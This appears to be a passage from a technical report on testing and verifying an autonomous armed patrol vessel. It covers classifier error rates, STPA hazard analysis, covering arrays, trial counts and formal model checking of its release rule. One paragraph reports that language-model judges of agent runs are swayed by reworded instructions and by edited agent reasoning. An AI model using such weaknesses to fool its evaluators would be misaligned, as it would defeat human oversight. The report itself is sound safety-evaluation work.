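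Few classifiers would reach that figure alone, but a misclassification doesn't always lead to an attack, because the vessel may take another look or ask an operator. If such checks stop 99 of every 100 mistaken identifications, the classifier can misidentify 1 contact in 2,000 and the patrol still meets its limit. Setting the requirement per patrol rather than per classification lets designers improve either the classifier or the checks, instead of relying on the classifier alone.

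This arithmetic is weakest in its assumption that errors are independent. An average error of 1% could come entirely from one model of trawler that makes up 1% of shipping and that the classifier always gets wrong. Patrols far from that fishing fleet would then contain no errors, while a patrol in the middle of it might contain dozens. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. Twenty copies of the vessel would all make the same mistake about the trawler, whereas twenty human crews would probably make different ones. It seems sensible to limit the error rate for the worst type of ship as well as the average rate.

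### When real targets are rare

A second problem is that most alarms can be false when few contacts are targets. Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 is a warship of the named class. The classifier is 99% sensitive, meaning that it flags 99% of real targets, and 99% specific, meaning that it passes over 99% of other ships. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are targets and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 ships. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

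At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, a patrol with 200 contacts produces about two false alarms, while fewer than one such patrol in five meets a real target. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a classifier that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of contacts correctly.

Rarity also distorts the confidence figure in the table. Sparrow and colleagues explain that developers commonly train a system for rare events on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because otherwise it would see very few positives. If the classifier's probabilities are correct for that even mix, a reported 99% means the evidence has multiplied the odds of a target by 99. At sea the odds start at 1 to 999, so the same evidence raises them to 99 to 999, which is again a probability of about 9%. Developers can correct for this only if they know the traffic, so the requirement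 ties the stated probabilities to results in the expected traffic.

Sparrow and colleagues also warn that when developers have few pictures of a rare ship, they reuse them, and the system may learn the peculiarities of those pictures. Holding some pictures back for testing helps little, because they resemble the ones used in training.

One remedy is for the vessel to examine each flagged ship again. If the second look is equally accurate and independent of the first, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to about 91%, though the share of targets missed also rises, from 1% to about 2%. But a second look with the same camera from the same angle will tend to repeat the first mistake, so in this case the requirement may need to specify how the vessel takes the second look.

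### Judging a plan when several would do

Every test needs a test oracle, a rule or judge that decides whether the behaviour was correct. A chart is enough to check the boundary of the area, but plans are harder to check because more than one may be acceptable. The vessel that scored one contact at 40 and another at 39 went north, but a competent captain might have gone south, and a test that accepted only "north" would fail good plans. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the same problem in agents built on language models, where one request can have several equally acceptable answers. A check has to allow legitimate variation and still catch faults.

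Luck makes it harder to judge a vessel's decisions by their results. A vessel that fires at a ship it rates as 30% likely to be a target has made a bad decision, even if the ship turns out to be one. A vessel can also rightly hold fire because a ferry is close, then lose the warship in fog. Luck mostly averages out over thousands of simulated patrols, but not over ten live trials.

The easiest test oracle to use is a score computed from outcomes, such as targets found, fuel burned and harm done. Someone has to decide how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose plan P gets 0.9 for mission effect and 0.6 for avoiding harm, and plan Q gets 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, P scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. If avoiding harm carries 70% of the weight, Q scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69.

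In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) try to calculate such weights automatically, because no commander could set them for a huge number of simulated choices. They reason that a measure which hardly varies does little to separate the options and should count for less, so they write that casualties that stay high in every scenario should get less weight. A commander could easily conclude that they should get more. People still approve the measures beforehand and pick the final option. But the method needs acceptable measures of harm to start with, and finding them is much of the difficulty for the patrol vessel.

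A low score may also mean that the task was impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) proposes running a separate planner that searches for any sequence of actions leading to the goal. If it finds one, the task was possible and the system under test missed it. If it finds nothing, the task may still be possible, because the search stops at a fixed depth.

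Expert panels can judge the decision itself. Experienced officers would see the information the vessel had when it decided, but not what happened next, since knowing the result tends to sway people. The Department of Defense warns that evaluating tasks with complex decisions is somewhat subjective. Several officers should therefore mark the same plans separately, so that testers can report how often they agree. Panels are also slow, so testers may be tempted to use a language model instead. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark to compare such automated judges with experts on whole runs, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdicts. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider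 these judges better suited to exploring and sorting test runs than to certifying a system.

The panel can use human performance as a baseline for its opinion. A navy could give trained crews the same sensor data and scenarios as the vessel, and require the vessel to do at least as well. The Department of Defense also suggests certifying a system task by task, as people earn qualifications during training, so the vessel might qualify to search and track long before it qualifies to attack. The comparison requires suitable human standards, which the department concedes may not exist. No crew qualification covers 48 hours of continuous work with only the vessel's cameras and radar. Average error rates can also hide different kinds of mistakes, since a machine that makes half as many mistakes as people may still make some that no person would.

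Testers can check some parts of a plan without relying on judgment. Software can read the log of a run and check it against rules that the vessel must never break, such as "no release after a hold order", whatever route it took. Richard and colleagues point out that such checks still work when exact outputs vary from run to run, as long as someone has defined the events the log must contain. Engineers can also write some of these rules in formal logic and try to prove that the system obeys them. But the rules set only a minimum, because a vessel could obey them all and still waste its whole patrol circling an empty corner of the square.

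Recording the vessel's reasons is the best way to tell judgment from luck. If the log holds the vessel's beliefs, the options it considered and their scores, the lucky shot at 30% is obvious. According to the Department of Defense, the drawbacks include more engineering, large volumes of data and, for some learned components, records that still do not explain the choice.

Testers of the patrol vessel should probably check the rules automatically on every run, use outcome scores to find suspicious runs, and reserve the panel and the detailed logs for those runs and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would notice bad decisions that ended well.

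### Finding the cause of a bad decision

Sparrow and colleagues propose a way to diagnose bad decisions to help engineers decide what to change. They first ask whether the system performed as expected and, if not, whether good performance was possible in those conditions. They then sort shortfalls into problems that must be endured, problems that engineers can reduce only by making something else worse, and problems that engineers can simply fix.

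One example is a radar that detects movement. A fast vehicle stands out from the ground, so if the radar misses it, the implementation has a fault that engineers should fix. A slow vehicle resembles bushes moving in the wind. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real vehicles, so somebody has to choose the balance. A parked vehicle may look exactly like an object in the background, in which case it may be impossible for any design within the size, weight and power limits to find it.

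If the shortfall looks fixable, testers trace it through the stages of perception, reasoning and selection that Haugh, Sparrow and Tate used in their other 2018 paper, comparing the system's world model with the true situation after each stage. A selection is bad if it conflicts with the mission's goals even though the world model was correct and complete.

Requirements also have to distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. A car's model may be accurate in every entry but omit temperature, so the car brakes badly on ice. Better algorithms will not fix this, and the car may need another sensor. Similarly, a vessel whose model has no entry for "under tow" needs a change to the model, and perhaps to its sensors, however good its algorithms are.

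Sparrow and colleagues use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to show why such questions cannot be answered from outcomes. Writing before investigators had finished, they listed several possible explanations. The car might have taken the pedestrian for a harmless object, put her in the wrong place, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have identified the danger but left the response to the safety driver because it raised so many false alarms. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and investigators could tell them apart only with a record of the car's world model.

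The method has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. There is no general theory of decision quality, so testers can judge decisions only within particular scenarios. Whether a world model is correct depends on the mission, and translating the model into terms that people can compare with reality may be difficult. Nobody knows how often each situation will occur in service, so ordinary statistical sampling can't provide a guarantee. Some software also has no clear division between perceiving, reasoning and selecting. This last limit probably matters more now than it did in 2018, because a single language model can do all three.

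### Deriving requirements from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding the rules that a system must never break. Many older methods start with parts that fail, but STPA treats safety as a control problem, so analysts also look for commands that could do harm even when every part works.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. First, analysts list the losses that stakeholders will not accept and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. Third, they look for unsafe commands, and fourth, for the reasons each might occur. The handbook tells analysts to keep words like "unsafe" and "unintended" out of the hazards, because the hazards are supposed to define those words.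 "The vessel makes an unintended engagement" would therefore fail as a hazard, although "unintended engagement" is the Pentagon's own term.

For the patrol vessel, one loss is the death of people the commander did not mean to attack. A hazard that could lead to this loss is that a weapon arrives while another ship is within 1,000 metres of the target. A second loss is mission failure, and the hazard that could lead to it is that a permitted target gets away. The planner controls the weapon through a release command, and analysts using STPA examine four ways any command can cause a hazard.

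| Command | Not giving it | Giving it | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release weapon | The planner does not release a weapon when a ship meets every condition for attack. | The planner releases a weapon while another ship is within 1,000 metres of the target. | The planner releases a weapon before it has finished identifying the ship. | Does not apply, because a release is a single event. |

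The entry under "Giving it" names the controller, the type of error, the command and the circumstances. Under the handbook, the entry also needs a fifth element, a link to the hazard, so that anyone can trace why it is there. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for turning such an entry into a requirement. For this entry, the template produces "The planner shall not give the release command when another ship is within 1,000 metres of the target."

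The last step is to work out why this might happen anyway. The planner's information could be old. If the radar data arrive 30 seconds late, a ferry travelling at 20 knots may be 900 metres from the target when the world model places it 1,200 metres away. The warship could also hide the ferry from the radar. Or a fault might release the weapon after the planner has ordered it to hold.

Another scenario shows that the requirement itself is wrong. Even if the planner follows the rule when it releases the weapon, the ferry can travel another 600 metres in the minute the weapon takes to arrive. The planner should hold fire whenever any ship could come within 1,000 metres before the weapon arrives, and the requirements should also limit the age of the positions it uses. Each scenario is also a test case, such as a ferry crossing at 20 knots while the radar data arrive 30 seconds late.

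Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other reviews miss. The Department of Defense describes a team that applied it to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, some involving unclear handovers between the software and people, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is a single case without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how another method would have done with the same effort.

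STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot supply the figure of 1 patrol in 1,000. The quality of its results also depends heavily on who takes part. Designers cannot always meet every requirement STPA produces. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) includes an optional last step in which analysts decide which requirements are realistic for the design.

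Tate and Sparrow warn that working backwards from a bad state to its causes may be impossible when the state results partly from a machine-learning component that nobody can interpret. An analyst can write "the recogniser mistakes the ferry for part of the warship" as a scenario, but cannot deduce which images would cause that mistake, so testers have to search for them.

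## Choosing test cases and the number of trials

An STPA scenario, such as a ferry crossing while the radar data arrive late, gives the patrol vessel's test team one case to run. The team also needs cases for ordinary patrols, covering the weather, traffic and states of repair expected in service. It then has to decide how many trials without a failure would be good evidence that the vessel is reliable. A set of cases that finds faults well usually gives a poor estimate of how often the vessel will fail, so the team has to plan for the two purposes separately.

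### Naming the conditions

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), argues that autonomy does not change the basic steps of test design. Testers still identify the system's tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points that lets them draw conclusions across those conditions. Each condition they vary is a factor, and the values it can take are its settings. An invented list of ten factors for the patrol vessel might look like this.

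| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sea state | Calm, slight, moderate, rough |
| Light | Full day, low sun, moonlit night, dark night |
| Visibility | Clear, haze, rain, fog |
| Other ships in the area | 5, 25, 100, 200 |
| Main type of traffic | Cargo ships, fishing boats, ferries, warships of other classes |
| Sensor health | All working, dirty camera, noisy radar, no position reports |
| Radio link | Steady, intermittent, lost at hour 20, absent throughout |
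| Target behaviour | Holds course, turns often, stops, heads for the boundary |
| Nearest ship to the target | Over 5 miles away, 2 miles away, crossing, alongside |
| When the target appears | Hour 1, hour 20, hour 40, hour 47 |

Ten factors with four settings each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. One vessel testing one combination per 48-hour patrol would need more than 5,700 years to try them all. A real list of factors would be longer. The Department of Defense names nine or more under weather alone, and thinks an autonomous system could easily have billions or trillions of combinations.

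The choice of settings matters as much as the choice of factors. The list includes hour 47 because no weapon may arrive after hour 48, and a planner is more likely to make mistakes close to a limit. Some combinations of settings are impossible. For example, no ship can stay alongside a target that keeps turning. When testers remove a case because it contains an impossible combination, they have to make sure other cases cover the possible pairs of settings it contained.

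### Designed experiments

Tests that start from an easy baseline and change one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors. Suppose the vessel's camera can identify the named class at 8 miles on a clear day, 6 miles on a foggy day and 7 miles on a clear night. A tester who adds up the losses will expect 5 miles on a foggy night, but the true figure might be 2. The tester would need a trial with both fog and darkness to find this out.

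A designed experiment changes several factors together in a planned pattern, so that every trial gives information about all of them. With three factors and two settings each, eight trials cover every combination, and testers can measure each factor's effect by comparing four trials with the other four. If they changed one factor at a time, they would need 16 trials to compare four with four (four at the baseline and four for each change), and they would learn nothing about how the factors interact. Pentagon regulations require statistical methods of this kind.

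These experiments work best for quantities that change smoothly, such as identification range or fuel use, because testers can fit an equation to the results and predict what happens at settings between the ones they tried. But a planner's choices can change abruptly. In the earlier example, a difference of two percentage points in probability sent the vessel south instead of north, which a smooth curve would not predict.

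### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing has the narrower aim of finding faults that a particular combination of settings triggers. It uses a covering array, a list of cases in which every combination of settings for any two factors (or any three, or more) appears at least once. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), four factors with two settings each have 16 possible combinations, but five cases cover every pair of settings. For the patrol vessel, the five cases could look like this.

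| Patrol | Sea | Light | Traffic | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Day | Sparse | Clean |
| 2 | Calm | Night | Busy | Dirty |
| 3 | Rough | Day | Busy | Dirty |
| 4 | Rough | Night | Sparse | Dirty |
| 5 | Rough | Night | Busy | Clean |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of settings. Fewer patrols are needed because each one tests six pairs at once.

The ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 pairs of settings, for a total of 720. Any pairwise set needs at least 16 cases, because two factors alone have 16 pairs of settings and each case can show only one of them. Ten factors need more than 16 cases because some pairs of settings must repeat. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) report in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* that 16 cases are enough for at most five factors with four settings. For ten factors, the smallest set they knew of had 24 cases. *On the Structure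 of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the exact minimum for seven such factors, so ten need at least that many.

| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Proven minimum of cases | Smallest set known in 2010 | Time at sea for one vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 720 | 21 | 24 | 48 days |
| Every triple | 7,680 | 76 | 112 | 7 months |
| Every four | 53,760 | 304 | 508 | 2.8 years |
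| Every five | 258,048 | 1,216 | 2,044 | 11 years |
| Every six | 860,160 | 4,864 | 11,197 | 61 years |

At sea, a navy could test every pair of factor values, and perhaps every triple if it used several vessels. Larger combinations realistically need a simulator. Testers don't have to construct the covering arrays themselves, because NIST offers a library of 21,964. However, Grömping, who catalogues covering arrays, notes that some of NIST's are substantially larger than the smallest known.

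### How many factors a fault involves

A set of 24 cases can contain at most 2,880 of the 7,680 triples, or 38%. Whether the missing triples matter depends on how many factors must coincide to trigger a fault.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one of those studies, on medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. None of the failures they reviewed needed more than six conditions. A single condition can be enough, as on the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled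 the ship.

NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests covering every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, but it adds that no such set of tests is guaranteed to find every defect.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rule applies to the patrol vessel. The evidence for it comes from conventional software, where programmers wrote out the conditions. A learned recogniser may fail because of a pattern spread across thousands of pixels, which no short list of factors describes. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for software whose testing depends on sequences of events, and planners fit that description.

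The closest evidence comes from the planner in Remote Agent, the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Nobody could check its plans before it carried them out. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000, *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*) tested it with pairwise cases. These cases differ from one another in so many settings that the cause of a failure is hard to find, so they added a second set of cases, each of which changed one setting from a baseline known to work.

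Of the 193 bugs reported, the single changes exposed 104, the pairwise cases exposed another 25, and the remaining 64 were found in other ways. The two sets together caught 32 of the 33 bugs that stopped the planner from finding a plan in time and 42 of the 51 that made a plan incorrect, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interfaces. These rates probably overstate the method's effectiveness, because they leave out any bugs that no one found.

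One bug that the team found by luck depended on the exact values of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the duration of a turn. The testers had mostly chosen their settings by intuition. With an equation linking these three quantities, they would have known which values to try. A larger covering array might still have missed the bug if it was built from the wrong values. The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability.

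### Faults that depend on order

A set of test cases can cover every pair of inputs and still miss a fault if the cases run in the wrong order. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2023), in *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, show this with a simple file system. Its fault appears only when the program fills a file and then tries to write more from where it stopped. Six cases that cover every pair all pass in the listed order, but the fault appears if testers swap the third and fourth.

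The paper proves that for every pair of settings to be followed later by every other pair, a series of tests must contain two complete pairwise sets, one after the other. For the patrol vessel, that means 48 sets of conditions in a row, which cover 720², or 518,400, ordered combinations. All 48 would have to occur within one patrol, because the vessel starts each patrol with a fresh world model. Conditions at sea don't change that fast, so these tests also need a simulator.

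Testers can also vary the order of events, such as losing the radio link, losing a camera, finding a target or meeting a ferry. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* lists a set of 14 tests that includes every order of any three of them, and a set of 72 that includes every order of any four. Other events may come in between. NIST allows this because, in failure reports, it generally mattered whether one event had happened at any point before another, not immediately before. Needing fewer tests helps when each one is slow, and Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), including an author from Eglin Air Force Base, had in mind equipment that took hours to test once.

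With a planner, testers control only part of the order of events. They can cut the radio link when they like, but the planner determines when the vessel approaches a contact. Testers therefore need to check the logs after the runs to find out which sequences occurred. Each event also occurs only once in each test, whereas a real camera may fail, recover and fail again.

### How many clean patrols are enough

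Suppose the team has fixed the faults it found and now wants to show that fewer than 1 patrol in 1,000 includes an unintended engagement. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean patrols in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual choice is to make *n* large enough that a vessel with an unacceptable rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

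*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 clean patrols. For small rates, 3/*p* is a good approximation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean patrols needed | Time for one vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 months |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 16 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 164 years |

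These times assume that the vessel never stops for fuel or repairs. Thirty patrols without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5%. A vessel that attacked the wrong ship on 1 patrol in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of completing 30 patrols without doing so.

The 95% means that a vessel exactly at the limit would fail this test 95% of the time, not that the vessel being tested has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

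Even a good vessel is also likely to fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 patrols, twice as good as required, would have at least one failure in 2,995 patrols 78% of the time. The team may therefore want to allow one failure. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and reducing this to 5% takes 4,742 patrols, or 26 years. Allowing two failures takes 6,294 patrols, or more than 34 years. In the small trial, a single failure in 30 patrols raises the lowest failure rate that the team can rule out from 9.5% to 14.9%.

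The team has to choose the number of allowed failures before the trial starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean patrols, sees one failure and only then extends the trial to 4,742. A vessel exactly at the limit can then pass with either no failures in 2,995 patrols or one in 4,742, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Showing that an event is rare takes many trials. The requirement to engage at least 70% of permitted targets needs far fewer. Nine successful engagements in a row would be enough to show this with 95% confidence, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.7) is 8.4.

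### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that patrols are independent, but patrols in the same month share weather and shipping, and copies of the vessel share blind spots. Suppose the team runs its 2,995 patrols in 100 sets of conditions, about 30 times each, and the conditions alone determine whether the vessel fails. The team then has only 100 independent results, which rule out failure rates above about 3%, not 0.1%. Using more vessels would shorten the calendar time but would not make the results more independent.

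It also assumes that the vessel stays the same throughout. No navy would leave software unchanged for 16 years, and once a team fixes the cause of a failure, it is, strictly speaking, testing a different vessel. How much of the earlier evidence still applies after a change is a separate question.

The assumption that fails most easily is that conditions occur as often in the tests as they will in service. A covering array violates it by design. If visibility has four settings, fog will appear in roughly a quarter of the cases, though it might affect only 2% of real patrols. If the vessel fails on 10% of foggy patrols and never otherwise, the tests will show a failure rate of 2.5% when the rate in service is 0.2%. The tests can just as easily understate the failure rate, if the vessel fails mainly in common conditions that the array includes only a few times. Testers can reweight the results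 if they know how common each condition is, but peacetime traffic is a doubtful guide to wartime traffic, and an opponent will change its behaviour. Even without an opponent, Remote Agent's testers saw the mission plan change radically at the last minute.

Finally, the number of clean patrols needed assumes that the team detects every failure. If its test oracle catches only half of the unintended engagements, that number doubles to 5,990.

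### Using earlier evidence and stopping early

To get more from limited trials, the Department of Defense recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine new results with earlier evidence, and sequential testing, in which testers use the results so far to decide what to do next. It gives no figures for either method.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the trials. If the team treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it needs 2,994 clean patrols to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than without a prior. A larger reduction has to come from other evidence. Suppose the vessel has completed 20,000 clean patrols in a simulator, and the team counts ten of those as worth one at sea. That adds the equivalent of 2,000 clean patrols, so the team needs only 994 real ones, which would take a little over five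 years. If the team instead counts a hundred simulated patrols as worth one, it still needs 2,794.

The result therefore depends heavily on an exchange rate that somebody has to choose. A simulator that leaves out the kind of trawler that confuses the vessel would produce any number of patrols without a failure. Still, a Bayesian analysis gives commanders what they probably want, the probability that the failure rate is acceptable. It also forces the team to state its exchange rate, so others can challenge it. A sensible report would show the result for several exchange rates, including zero.

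In sequential testing, the team decides after each patrol whether to accept the vessel, reject it or continue, using rules set in advance. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two failure rates. Suppose the team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a vessel that fails on 1 patrol in 1,000, and at most a 5% chance of rejecting one that fails on 1 in 10,000. A trial of fixed length would need 6,294 patrols, with up to two failures allowed. Under Wald's rule, the team accepts the vessel after 3,270 patrols without a failure. One failure extends the trial to about 5,830 patrols if no others follow, and the team rejects the vessel if it fails twice within about the first 1,840. For a vessel that fails on 1 patrol in 10,000, reaching a decision would take roughly 4,000 patrols on average.

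Sequential testing saves about a third of the patrols and lets the team look at the results as often as it likes, which would spoil an ordinary trial. It still takes 3,270 patrols, compared with 2,995 for the simple zero-failure test. The extra patrols reduce the chance of rejecting the good vessel, which the simple test would reject about 26% of the time. Sequential testing needs the same independence, stable software and realistic conditions as the simple formula. Neither method makes it practical to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000 with one vessel at sea, unless the team already has strong evidence from elsewhere.

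### Signs of inadequate coverage in a test report

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, combinations or decision paths that a set of tests has exercised, so any coverage figure needs a denominator. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, four factors with two settings each have 24 pairs of settings, so tests that include 19 of those pairs have a pair coverage of 19/24, or 79%. A claim of "95% coverage" is nearly useless without a definition of what was counted. It may refer to code coverage, the share of the program's lines that ran during testing. The Department of Defense warns that code coverage does not necessarily indicate whether testers have covered the whole system's conditions. In 2000, Smith and colleagues knew of no formal coverage measure designed for planners.

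Readers should check which factors and settings the test report lists and which it leaves out. A single "night" setting, for example, does not distinguish moonlight from darkness. The report should name the combinations that nobody tested and give a reason for each, because a team can raise its coverage by declaring awkward combinations impossible. Trials run only in good weather and light traffic will make the vessel look better than it is. If every trial starts with full tanks, working sensors and an empty world model, the results will be poor evidence of how the vessel performs at hour 40 of a difficult patrol.

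A team that reports zero failures should state the highest failure rate the trials could not rule out and list any trials it stopped, repeated or left out. Suppose a team reports that the patrol vessel completed 240 patrols with no unintended engagement and covered 100% of pairs. Applying the formula to 240 trials appears to rule out failure rates above 1.2%. But if the appendix shows that the team ran the same 24 pairwise cases ten times each, there may be only 24 independent results, and the limit rises to about 12%. Even that limit would apply only if the 24 cases resembled the patrols the vessel will make in service, and they may not, because the team chose them to cover pairs.

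## Proving properties of the planner and enforcing limits in operation

Even a long series of trials covers only a few of the patrols that the vessel could make. Formal verification can check some rules in every case that a precise description of the planner allows, including sequences of events that no tester would think to try. Engineers write a rule in mathematical logic, then use software to show that the system as described always obeys it. The method suits rules about how the planner uses its information, but it can't show that the information is true. It also can't stop a vessel that has already gone wrong, so a weapon also needs simple devices that enforce its limits at sea.

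### Searching every reachable state

Model checking is formal verification by exhaustive search. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. A much simplified model of a patrol vessel might have four variables: its mode (searching, tracking, engaging or returning), the class of its contact (permitted, other or undecided), whether the contact is inside the area, and whether time remains. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible states.

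The engineer then writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". For example, □ ¬collision means that the vessel never collides, and ◇ home means that it eventually gets home.

The model checker starts from the initial state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and so on. It skips states it has already visited, so with 48 states the search has to end. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it returns a counterexample, the path that led there. Suppose the planner checks the class, area and time while tracking, switches to engaging, and releases a weapon at the next step. The checker might return this path:

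1. The vessel is searching.
2. It tracks a contact of the permitted class, inside the area, with time remaining.
3. All three checks pass and the vessel switches to engaging.
4. A new reading puts the target outside the area.
5. The vessel releases a weapon.

Every step follows the program. The fault is the gap between the check and the release, which might last a few milliseconds. A trial would expose it only if a reading changed during that gap. The engineer can fix it by making the check and the release a critical section, which is code that no other part of the program may interrupt. If the checker then examines every reachable state and finds no violation, it has proved the rule for this description of the vessel.

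For a rule containing "eventually", the checker looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the required event. SPIN, a model checker used at NASA, uses the same search for both kinds of rule. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that SPIN converts the opposite of the rule into a small machine that accepts only runs that break the rule. It then searches for a run that both this machine and the system allow, and if there is none, the rule holds.

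Twelve decisions with five options each gave 244 million sequences in the earlier example. A model checker can cover them all without running each one, because many pass through the same states and it examines each state only once. This greatly reduces the work only if the description of each state leaves out most of the vessel's history.

### Programs built from beliefs and plans

Model checking is easier when a program represents its reasons explicitly, as does a type of symbolic program called a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the statements it currently stores as true, rightly or wrongly. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now.

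GWENDOLEN is a programming language for such agents, in which each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. For the patrol vessel, the trigger might be a new contact, the guard might require enough fuel and no hold order, and the body might be the action "approach". A reader can therefore find in the program the conditions for every action.

Engineers verify GWENDOLEN programs with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) notes that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. This removes the risk that engineers verify a model and then field a program that differs from it. AJPF runs the program on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take another branch. Whenever the program requests sensor readings, AJPF tries every combination that the engineers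 have allowed.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applied AJPF to a search robot, a group of satellites and a car. The robot looks for a person buried in rubble and may leave only when it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty. On a nine-square grid, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

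The satellites had to take up positions in a formation. Dennis and colleagues reported how many states AJPF generated for them and how long it took on a dual-core laptop.

| What AJPF examined | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite without faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
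| A leader arranging four satellites in a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| A leader switching between two formations | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The largest run proved a fairly weak property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. The researchers also proved that the satellite recovers from a failure and reaches its position, but only for one thruster. Including the other two made the search too large to finish in a reasonable time.

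The satellite software had already worked in simulation and on test hardware, where the team deliberately introduced faults. Model checking still revealed situations that the software did not handle, such as a repaired thruster reporting a fault again, and the team added plans for them.

For the car, AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. Other researchers had already proved that a particular formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. If the car calculates that distance correctly, the two proofs cover both the physics and the decision. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) verifies that when a simulated taxi cannot avoid a crash, it picks an obstacle labelled low-damage over one labelled moderate. The simulated environment supplies those labels, so the proof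 does not cover a taxi that mislabels an obstacle.

### A rule for the patrol vessel

A similar rule for the patrol vessel would look like this, for every contact *c*:

□ ( **A** release(*c*) → ( **B** permitted(*c*) ∧ **B** in_area(*c*) ∧ **B** in_time(*c*) ) )

**A** marks an action by the vessel, **B** marks something it believes, → means "only if", and ∧ means "and". In words, the vessel never releases a weapon at a contact unless it believes that the contact is of the permitted class, inside the area and within the time limit. As in the earlier requirements, "permitted" means a probability of at least 99%, and "in_area" and "in_time" refer to when the weapon arrives.

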